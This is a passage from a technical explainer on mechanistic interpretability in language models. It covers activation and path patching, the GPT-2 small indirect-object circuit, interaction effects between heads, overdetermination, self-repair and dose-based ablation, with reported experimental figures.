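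To test the rankings, they steered the top heads, mostly by adding or substituting average activity from the contrasting prompts, and had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct judge the responses. A response counted as a success only if it showed the intended behaviour and was relevant and fluent. Averaged over all settings, steering succeeded 40% of the time with heads chosen by patching, 34% with heads chosen by probes, 27% with random heads and 26% with heads chosen by zeroing. This is further evidence against using zeros as replacement values, although the test favours patching somewhat, because steering inserts much the same change that patching does. Probes did better than patching in some settings. For example, with one method of steering Qwen towards verse, the success rate was 45% for probes and 20% for patching.

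These averages come from the same prompts the researchers used to choose the heads. On new datasets, the best settings succeeded 10–30% of the time for sycophancy, 40–80% for refusal and 20–80% for verse. Steering every head often worked about as well, and on the original haiku prompts, steering even a random 3% of heads could succeed every time. Successfully steering a behaviour through certain heads is therefore weak evidence that those heads normally produce it.

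In the sycophancy pairs, a model that praises the haiku when the user loves it and criticises it when the user hates it is sycophantic both times. Comparing the two prompts can therefore identify heads that pass on the user's opinion, but not heads that determine whether the model defers to it. The method also compares only one wording of each response, and a sum over 128 tokens doesn't show whether a head affects the whole text or just the opening words.

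### Patching one decision at a time

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, instead divide a long response into single choices. Their puzzles give a model facts and numbered rules, and the model writes out a chain of deductions. Most tokens in the chain are predictable. The uncertain ones occur mainly where the model chooses a fact to use, decides whether to stop adding facts, or chooses a rule.

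For each type, they build corrupted prompts of equal length in which a different choice is right. To study the choice of rule, for example, they move a rule the model should use to a different number and put a rule whose condition no fact satisfies under the old number. In both runs, they supply the correct reasoning up to the decision, so the next token is the decision and they can use the ordinary logit difference. They drop pairs in which the corruption changes this difference by less than 0.5.

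The position patched determines what the result means. Patching at the altered facts or rules finds heads that take in the information, while patching at the token just before the decision finds heads that use it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, patching 30 of the 1,024 heads just before the decision restored nearly all of the logit difference for choosing facts and rules. For stopping, patching the same proportion of heads restored roughly 60–85% across the models tested. These figures come from fresh puzzles and held up under three ways of writing the reasoning. The heads that take in information were in earlier layers and had weaker effects, probably because several carry the same information.

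Nguyen and colleagues also zeroed the leading heads for all three decisions, about 3% of all heads. The models' accuracy on individual steps fell almost to zero, while zeroing the same number of random heads did far less damage. The models still wrote deductions in the correct format, so the leading heads matter more for the content of the reasoning than for its form. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, also fell, though by less, and some of the damage may come from zeroing itself.

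Supplying the correct reasoning makes each decision measurable, but it removes the model's own mistakes and any effect that one choice has on later ones. Without the supplied reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B got only about 50% and 65% of the steps right, respectively. One set of prompts targeted a property of the whole chain by changing the order in which the worked examples explored the facts. The heads found with these prompts had weaker effects and varied more between models. The approach also needs a token where the decision is visible, which a flattering review of a haiku, for example, may not have.

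## Path patching step by step

The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small make later heads attend less to the repeated name, but activation patching alone can't show this. It measures a head's combined effect on the logit difference through every path to the output, so a head such as 8.6 could get the same score by writing "Mary" directly into the residual stream.

Wang and colleagues devised path patching to measure one route at a time. It changes what one component receives from another and keeps the other routes at their original values. Statisticians call the resulting quantity a path-specific effect, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues take its formal definition from Avin and colleagues (2005).

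### Four runs of the model

The researcher chooses a sender, which is an attention head, and a receiver, which is either an input to a later head or the final residual stream.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save every head's output.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and save every head's output.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output replaced by its corrupted value. Hold every other head's output at its clean value, but let the MLPs and the rescaling steps recompute. Save what now arrives at the receiver.
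4. Run the clean prompt once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the saved value. Everything after the receiver computes as usual. Record the logit difference.

The drop from the clean run measures how much the behaviour depends on that connection. This is noising applied to one connection instead of a whole head. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 prompt pairs.

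Run 3 isolates the connection by freezing the other heads. A head between the sender and the receiver gets an altered input, but its output stays at the clean value, so it can't pass the change on. Nguyen and colleagues used a variant that doesn't freeze anything. Their score for a pair of heads includes effects that pass through the heads in between, so a high score doesn't establish that one head feeds the other directly.

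Because the MLPs recompute their outputs, a path from the sender through an MLP to the receiver still counts as direct. A head can therefore have a large "direct" effect on the logits even if its output affects them only after an MLP transforms it.

The receiver can be a later head's query, key or value on its own. Replacing the query or a key tests whether the sender affects where the later head attends, and replacing a value tests whether the sender affects what that head copies.

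### A worked example

Suppose a model has two heads, A and B, where B copies A and the output is A + 2B. On the clean prompt, A and B are both 1, so the output is 3. On the corrupted prompt, A is 0.

| What the researcher changes | A, as the output reads it | B | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| A's output, everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Only the path from A to the output | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
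| Only the path from A to B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Activation patching gives the second row, where the output drops by 3, but it doesn't show which path carries the effect. To test the direct path from A to the output, run 3 sets A to 0 and freezes B at 1, which leaves an output of 2. To test the path through B, run 3 sets A to 0 and records the 0 that B would receive. Run 4 then sets A back to 1 and gives B the recorded 0, which leaves an output of 1. The path through B therefore accounts for 2 of the 3 lost, or two thirds of A's effect.

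The two path effects add up to 3 only because the output is a sum. If the output were A × B, the clean value would be 1, and corrupting either path alone would reduce it to 0.

### Tracing the missing name through GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work out how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", a task they call indirect object identification. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name higher than the other 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The researchers made the corrupted prompts by keeping each sentence's template and replacing its names with three unrelated ones.

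They started at the logits and worked backwards. At each stage they tested every earlier head as a sender, looked at what the important ones attended to, and then made those heads the next receivers.

**Heads that write the name.** With the final residual stream as the receiver, only a few heads in the last layers had large effects. Corrupting the path from heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference. These are the name movers, which attend from the final "to" back to "Mary". To check whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the internal state at each name through a head's value and output matrices and then the unembedding. For all three heads, the original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to names in the same way but lower the score of the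 name they attend to.

**Heads that direct the name movers.** Wang and colleagues next used the name movers' queries as receivers. They left out the values because the name movers appear simply to copy, and the keys because "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its position to hold much about the task. These reasons are plausible but were not tested. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 stood out as senders. They attend from the final "to" to the second "John", and corrupting their paths to the queries makes the name movers attend more to the first "John". These are called S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence.

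These heads could steer attention away from "John" by passing on the name itself or by passing on where it first appeared. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from sentences in which one or both kinds of information were reversed or, in the case of the name, replaced with an unrelated one. A simple sum fitted the results, with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

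logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here position is 1 when the position information is intact and −1 when it is reversed. Name is 1 when the name information is intact, −1 when it is reversed and 0 when the name is unrelated. Position matters more than twice as much as name. With both reversed, the measured logit difference was −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary".

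**Heads that detect the repetition.** The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" but carry information about the position of the first, so some earlier head must have moved that information to the second "John". Path patching to the S-inhibition heads' values at the second "John" found four heads. Two of them, called duplicate token heads, attend to the first "John". The other two behave like induction heads, which attend to the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, in this case "and". Path patching to the S-inhibition heads' keys added three more heads with similar but less distinct attention patterns.

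An induction head can attend to the right position only if the position of "and" already holds the information that "John" came just before. Path patching to the induction heads' keys at that position found two heads, 2.2 and 4.11, that supply this information.

| Group | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at "and" that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
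| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to the word after the first |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry this information to the end and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the end |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute mainly when the name movers are missing |

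Wang and colleagues found the eight backup heads only when they removed all three name movers and the logit difference fell by just 5%. The circuit has 26 heads. Since each matters only at certain positions, the circuit covers 1.1% of the model's head-position pairs. Replacing the outputs of all the other heads with average values preserves 87% of the logit difference.

The MLPs were left running throughout, and the model can't do the task without them. Replacing the first MLP's output with its average made the model prefer the wrong name. No later MLP mattered much individually, but replacing all of them together brought the logit difference down to −1.1. The circuit therefore explains how information about the names moves between positions, but much less of what happens to it at each position.

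### How well the explanation holds up

Wang and colleagues summarise the circuit as an algorithm: find the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the remaining name. To test this, they added a sentence that mentions "Mary" again, so that both names are repeated. The model then chose the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors.

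This supports the idea that the model relies on detecting duplicates. But the model was still right 77% of the time, even though an algorithm that discards every duplicate would have no name left to choose. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the circuit behind this success, using their own sentences with two or three mentions of "Mary". The circuit they found used all of the original heads. Its connections overlapped with the original ones by 92% for two mentions and 85% for three, and the new connections came from the extra words. The evidence therefore supports the list of heads better than the three-step description of what they do.

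Averaging over many sentences may also hide the fact that the model uses more than one mechanism. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each sentence by working out which earlier outputs cause a head to attend where it does. Their method needs one run of the model and no patching. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into distinct clusters that depended heavily on the order of the names, and Wang and colleagues had averaged over both orders.

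Researchers still use the backward search. Two papers from 2026 use it to study how models track objects as a text describes them moving between containers. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* identified four groups of heads, one after another. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* ran five stages, patching queries and values separately and keeping the strongest senders each time. Researchers originally used their own judgment to decide which heads counted as important. *APP* (2025) describes an automatic version that includes a head if its effect is far enough from the average, measured in standard deviations, and sets a stricter threshold for heads further from the receiver.

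### Testing a whole set of paths

The backward search measures one connection at a time. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) generalised the method to test a complete explanation at once. A hypothesis is a list of the paths from input to output that matter. To test it, the researcher gives those paths the clean prompt and all the others the corrupted prompt. If the list is right, the output should be the same as when every path gets the clean prompt.

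This requires sending different inputs down paths that share components. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, which each add their output to the residual stream. Written out in full, its output is

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat each occurrence as a separate input. To test whether f₁ uses f₀'s output, a researcher can put the corrupted prompt into the innermost x and leave the clean prompt in the other three. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, so the software computes repeated terms only once.

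The score compares the resulting change in the output with the change from corrupting everything:

proportion explained = 1 − (average change from corrupting the unlisted paths) / (average change from corrupting all paths)

In the A + 2B example, the hypothesis that only the path through B matters leaves 1 of the total change of 3 unexplained, so it explains 67%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues take the size of the change on each example before averaging, so that errors in opposite directions can't cancel.

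They tried this on the standard account of induction heads, in a model with two layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. In that account, a first-layer head records at each position which token came before. An induction head in the second layer then compares the current token with those records, attends to the match and copies the token it finds there. The model had one clear previous-token head, 0.0, and two induction heads, 1.5 and 1.6. They tested the account on 100,000 passages of ordinary web text, where a score of 0% meant it did no better than assuming that the induction heads don't matter.

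| Paths in the hypothesis | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| The standard account | 28.2% |
| Also first-layer heads that attend to their own position | 48.6% |
| Also the last few tokens, so that longer sequences can match | 55.2% |
| Also paths that let head 1.5 copy tokens without a match | 73.5% |

The standard account left out most of what these heads do on real text. The largest gain came from accounting for some first-layer heads that mostly attend to the token they are updating and pass on a transformed copy of it, which the induction heads also use as input. The final addition came from looking at individual tokens where the hypothesis failed, where head 1.5 appears to raise the probability of certain words, such as proper nouns, simply because they have already occurred.

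A high score still doesn't mean that the list is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of several identical components that determine the output by majority vote. Any majority of them explains 100%, and the rest appear not to matter. The same caution applies to their result for GPT-2 small, where the paths through 8 of the 144 heads explained 98.0% on prompts that give the first number of a range.

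Testing whole paths also separates effects that the four-run method combines. In run 4, the receiver's changed output can spread to everything after it, so the result includes every path that shares that connection. *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) follows a change along a single path from input to output. Its search recovered 97.5% of the components in the indirect-object circuit but only 47.6% of the connections. It scored well on GPT-2 small but poorly on Qwen2.5, which has more layers, probably because it examined too few of the possible paths there.

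### The same heads in other tasks

A circuit for one kind of sentence would be of limited use if every task had its own circuit. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the search in GPT-2 medium and found the same main groups of heads. One difference was that this model's negative head attends to the repeated name and lowers its score, which helps the model predict the correct name.

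They then searched for the circuit behind a seemingly unrelated task. A prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ask for the colour of the pencil. Of the 32 heads in this circuit, 25 (78%) were also in the indirect-object circuit. In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word and late heads copy the answer. The heads in between direct the late heads towards the right answer in the colour task, whereas the S-inhibition heads in the indirect-object task direct them away from the wrong one.

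GPT-2 medium always named one of the three colours but picked the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all three colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and the negative head to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Changing the inhibition heads alone raised it to 81.5%. The later heads attended less to the wrong colours after the change, which shows that they respond to inhibition in the colour task as they do in the indirect-object task. The intervention is not a way to improve the model, because it requires knowing which colours are wrong.

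The overlap was much smaller for other tasks. Only 3 of 18 components in a circuit for choosing a later year were also in the indirect-object circuit, as were only 4 of 16 in a circuit for naming capital cities. The overlap between the two main tasks also shrank in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the strongest direct effects on each task and found five in common in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL, although several of the XL heads copied words in both tasks.

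Even a high overlap can be hard to interpret. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits for six tasks in models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and found that they overlapped even when the tasks had little in common. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit when the circuits were found with one method, and by 5.4 points more with a second method. The shared components may therefore be ones that the model needs for almost any task. This concern applies less to the 78% figure, which counts only attention heads, because 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B were MLPs.

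A shared head may also play a different role in each task. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave five models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters the same facts about which points in a small network are connected, and changed only the question. They then altered one head's output by a fixed amount and measured the response in later heads, letting everything in between change. The pattern of responses depended on the question in all five models. In the smallest, changing the question more than doubled one head's effect on a later one. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they also edited the internal activity so that the model answered a different question from the one in the prompt, and the same heads began responding to a different fact.

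## How heads compensate for and depend on one another

Suppose a model's answer depends on two heads, A and B. Both are on for the clean prompt and off for the corrupted one. The output is 1 if the model gives the clean answer and 0 otherwise. The effect of patching A depends on whether the model needs both heads or just one of them.

| | Either head is enough | The model needs both heads |
|---|---|---|
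| Clean run | 1 | 1 |
| Clean run with A corrupted | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted run with A restored | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| Noising effect of A | 0 | 1 |
| Indirect effect of A (denoising) | 1 | 0 |

A researcher who tests two heads one at a time can wrongly conclude that neither matters. This happens with noising alone if either head is enough to produce the behaviour, and with denoising alone if the model needs both.

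### The interaction term

The gap between the two results measures how far a head's effect depends on everything else in the model. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call this gap the interaction, a term they take from epidemiology. They derive it from the same four outputs. With a as the clean prompt, a′ as the corrupted one and M as the head's output, subtracting the indirect effect, Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′), from the noising effect, Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)), leaves

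interaction = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

It follows that

noising effect = indirect effect + interaction

total effect = direct effect + indirect effect + interaction

For head A, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when either head is enough, and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 when both are necessary. A positive interaction means that the head has a larger effect when the rest of the model is on the clean prompt, and a negative one means that it has a smaller effect, often because other components already have the same effect.

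An interaction can reverse the direction of an effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues cite a medical study in which drinking alcohol raised the risk of a stomach infection in younger people and lowered it in older people. No single number describes the effect of alcohol in that study, or the effect of a head with a large interaction.

### When the interaction is large

Two things limit the size of the interaction. One is how far the change of prompt moves the head's output and the rest of the residual stream at that layer. The other is how curved the function is that turns the residual stream into the final logit difference. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

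|interaction| ≤ (change in the head) × (change in the rest) × (greatest curvature)

Each change is the length of the difference between the clean and corrupted vectors. Curvature is how quickly the function's slope changes over the region between the four runs. If the later layers are linear in that region, the curvature and the interaction are both zero, however different the prompts are. If the curvature stays the same, halving both changes cuts the limit on the interaction to a quarter, while the head's own effect falls by only about half. Small edits to a prompt therefore reduce the interaction more than they reduce the effects researchers want to measure.

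To see how much this matters in practice, Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads in a model twice, once by noising and once by denoising. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean they were identical.

| Task | How the corrupted prompt differs | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
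| Indirect object | The two names trade places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Choosing a later year | The last two digits of the starting year become 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | Unrelated names replace the originals | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object | Unrelated names replace the originals | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Choosing a later year | The last two digits of the starting year become 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

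Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain the pattern by how similar the two prompts are. The number of changed words is a poor measure of this similarity, since the agreement task and the year task each change a single item but give very different correlations. The relevant measure is how much the edit changes the model's internal activity, which a researcher can only find by running the model. The two lowest correlations come from base models with at most about 1.6 billion parameters, so the rankings can diverge without post-training or 70 billion parameters.

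Some of the models that researchers use to test their methods have little or no interaction between components. Tracr, for example, converts a short piece of code into a working transformer whose correct circuit is known in advance. It stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. As a result, the effects of a component and of everything around it usually add up. Vaidvanathan and colleagues checked 129 of these compiled models and found essentially no interaction in 99 of them. Recovering the right circuit in such a model doesn't test whether a method can handle interaction, which is one of the main difficulties in trained models.

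### Heads that one ranking misses

We can tell which heads each ranking gets wrong in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the heads' roles by removing them in groups. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads on 1,000 prompt pairs, using unrelated names in the corrupted prompts. The effects below are in logit difference, and some sums are off by 0.001 because of rounding.

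| Head | Group | Indirect effect | Interaction | Noising effect | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
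| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |

Head 9.9 is the strongest name mover. Restoring its clean output in the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, because that output carries "Mary". Corrupting it in the clean run (noising) lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, because the rest of the model compensates for most of the loss. Noising head 9.6, another of the three name movers, slightly improves the model's answer, so 9.6 comes third from last when heads are ranked by the effect of noising.

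Noising also ranks seven of the eight backup heads lower than denoising does. Wang and colleagues found that four of the eight behave like name movers. These four rank between 4th and 12th by denoising, but between 15th and 128th by noising.

Denoising misses most of the heads that support the name movers. Noising ranks all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads among the top 26, the number of heads in the circuit, but denoising ranks only head 5.5 that high. These heads only help to steer attention, so restoring one has almost no effect when the corrupted prompt has no "Mary" to attend to.

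Choosing prompts that keep the interaction small doesn't solve this, because two rankings can agree when they miss the same heads. When the two names trade places, the rankings nearly agree, but noising leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which came second with unrelated names.

The indirect effect also varied widely between prompt pairs, with a standard deviation larger than its average for 22 of the 26 circuit heads. With 1,000 pairs the averages are still precise, but a study with 20 pairs could easily rank the heads in a different order.

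### Two rocks and one bottle

When either of two heads is enough to produce a behaviour, the behaviour is overdetermined, a problem philosophers studied long before network patching. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives a standard example. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, both rocks hit it at the same moment, and it shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so if a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither rock broke the bottle. Any method that removes one component at a time will miss such causes.

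Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's breaks it before Billy's arrives. Philosophers call this preemption, and Mueller classes backup heads as a case of it. Preemption is easier to handle than true overdetermination, because a researcher who removes the cause already found and searches again will find the other one. In true overdetermination, removing any single cause has no effect, so the researcher has no initial finding to work from. Testing every combination is impractical, since a model with 5,120 heads has about 13 million pairs and 22 billion sets of three.

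Mueller recommends testing in both directions, by removing a component when it is active and inserting its activity when it is not. But in 2024 Mueller also noted that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same answer, their contributions usually add up, and each has some measurable effect. Partial overlap is probably more typical. In GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing a later year, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that replacing one early MLP with its average lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and replacing another lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum. Testing the MLPs separately therefore detected both but understated their combined effect.

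The same kind of joint test shows that "backup" covers several sorts of head. Backup heads that stand in for the name movers should matter more once the three name movers are corrupted. The noising effect of head 10.2 does rise, from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 goes from harming the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. But the effects of heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, three of the four that most resemble name movers, change by 0.02 at most. The comparison with Wang and colleagues is not exact, because they replaced the name movers with average values and then measured only direct effects. Still, a negative interaction alone does not show that a head is a reserve for a particular other head.

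Corrupting more heads can do less damage. Corrupting the 26 heads of the circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, while corrupting all 144 lowers it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit is intact, but lower it by 1.08, towards the wrong name, once the circuit is corrupted. This makes the faithfulness scores that researchers use to test a circuit harder to interpret, because those scores depend on how the outside heads behave.

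Another problem, described by Mueller, is that causal dependence is not transitive along a chain of heads. One head can strongly affect a second, and the second can strongly affect the output, while the first has no measurable effect on the output. The same thing happens when a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking caused the survival, but the boulder did not cause the survival, because the hiker would have lived without it.

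Mueller shows that a search that keeps only components with an effect on the final answer can miss earlier steps in the computation. The example is Pythia-70M, a small model, continuing numbered lists. An earlier study had used such a search and found a component that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller repeated the search with that component's own activity as the outcome, and found parts of the first layer that respond to particular numbers, then parts that respond to lists of numbers, and then parts that respond to increasing sequences. The backward search in path patching has a similar weakness, because Wang and colleagues scored each connection by its effect on the final logit difference. However, including purely local connections makes the circuit much larger, and much of it may have little to do with the behaviour.

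### The Hydra effect

When researchers remove a component and later ones make up part of the loss, they call it self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied it in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They measured the importance of each layer in two ways:

1. They passed the layer's output straight through the unembedding matrix, which gives its direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer.
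2. They replaced the layer's output at the last position with its output on other prompts, 15 for each test, and measured how far the same logit fell.

For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the replaced layer's direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because replacing a layer removes its direct effect and may also disrupt the layers after it. McGrath and colleagues then compared the direct effect of every later layer before and after the replacement, and found two reasons for the smaller fall.

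The first reason gave the paper its title, which refers to the Hydra, a monster that grows new heads when it loses one. In the paper's examples, attention layer 20 raised the answer's logit much more after an earlier attention layer was removed, while the effects of most other attention layers hardly changed.

The other reason is that late MLPs normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, and lower it less once an attention layer stops promoting that answer. Suppose an attention layer adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7, for a combined contribution of 0.3. Removing the attention layer also removes the MLP's response, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. No other component has taken over the attention layer's role, even though 70% of the loss appears to have been repaired.

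Attention layers accounted for more of the compensation after an early replacement, but by layer 23 of 32 nearly all of it came from the MLPs. Compensation was also most predictable at layer 23, where the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variation between prompts. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, attention layers and MLPs together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

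Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads were a product of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. Dropout cannot be the general explanation, because Chinchilla was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components and so favour spare capacity. Their experiments replaced entire attention layers on one narrow type of prompt, so they don't show what happens when a single head is removed.

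### Self-repair of single heads

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text. They used models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families and up to a million tokens from a general training dataset. They replaced one head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

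If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda averaged this over the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. In every model they tested, many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair, though rarely enough to make up for the head's whole contribution.

Part of it happens even after the very last head, when there is no other head or MLP left to respond. Removing a head tends to make the residual stream smaller, so the rescaling before the unembedding divides it by less and every remaining contribution grows. With S as the original scaling factor and S′ as the new one,

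change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the loss of the head's contribution. For one head in Pythia-160M, the scaling factor shrank on 91% of these tokens when Rushing and Nanda inserted values from other text, on 99% when they inserted the average, and on all of them when they inserted zeros.

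They estimate that rescaling makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. This is only a rough guide, because the ratio took extreme values on many tokens and they capped it between 0 and 100% before averaging. They say the average could partly reflect the roughly 30% of tokens on which rescaling outweighs the head's whole direct effect.

A few neurons in the late MLPs supply much of the remaining compensation. After one head was removed from Llama-7B, the most helpful of the last layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Many of these neurons had been suppressing the correct token and suppressed it less once the head was gone, as in McGrath and colleagues' account of the MLPs. The neurons that compensate differ from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than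 16% of the tokens tested.

For some heads, the amount of self-repair was not clearly related to the direct effect, and on some tokens it exceeded the direct effect, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. They were less worried about its effect on circuit discovery, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest, and a head that loses half its measured effect to self-repair may still stand out. Heads near the threshold are the most likely to be misclassified. Their method covers only heads that write directly to the logits, and they mention, without a systematic test, that previous token and induction heads don't seem to benefit from self-repair.

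### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like repair is a connection that was already there. Ablation, which means removing a component or replacing its output, compares only two states, with the component present or absent. Two measurements are not enough to tell a reserve that switches on when needed from a component that always responds in proportion to its input, so Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal gradually.

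They asked four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, to judge whether factual statements were true. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model they identified one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, that carried between 53% and 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They then set the core's activity to

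activity = midpoint + dose × (value on this statement − value on its partner) / 2

A dose of 1 leaves the core unchanged, a dose of −1 gives it the partner's value, and a dose of 0 sets it halfway between the two, where it no longer distinguishes true from false.

Every standard ablation applies some dose on this scale, but the researcher doesn't choose the dose. Suppose a neuron's activity is 6 on the true statement (a dose of 1) and 2 on the false one (a dose of −1), so the midpoint, 4, is a dose of 0. Setting the neuron to zero then gives a dose of −2, which pushes it further towards "false" than the false statement does. Using the neuron's average value is safer but still imprecise. In GPT-2 small, replacing the output of name mover head 9.6 with its average gave a dose outside the natural range of −1 to 1 for 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for head 9.9.

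At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured what later components contributed to the right verdict. They swapped a component's activity for its value on the partner statement, with the partner's core dosed in the same way, and recorded how much the margin for the right answer fell. Within the natural range, the results roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = baseline + slope × dose

They call a component with a negative slope a counterweight, because it opposes the core. One neuron in Gemma has a baseline of about −0.2 and a slope of about −0.7, so the line gives a contribution of −0.9 in the normal model, −0.2 when the core is neutral and +0.5 when the core is reversed. Removing the core would raise this neuron's contribution by 0.7, and a researcher might therefore call it a backup, even though its response to the core follows the same line throughout.

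Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, which push the same way as the core. This ratio is not typical of a whole model, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" and "lie". They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and tested them at ½ and −½, where the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

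### How far the dose account reaches

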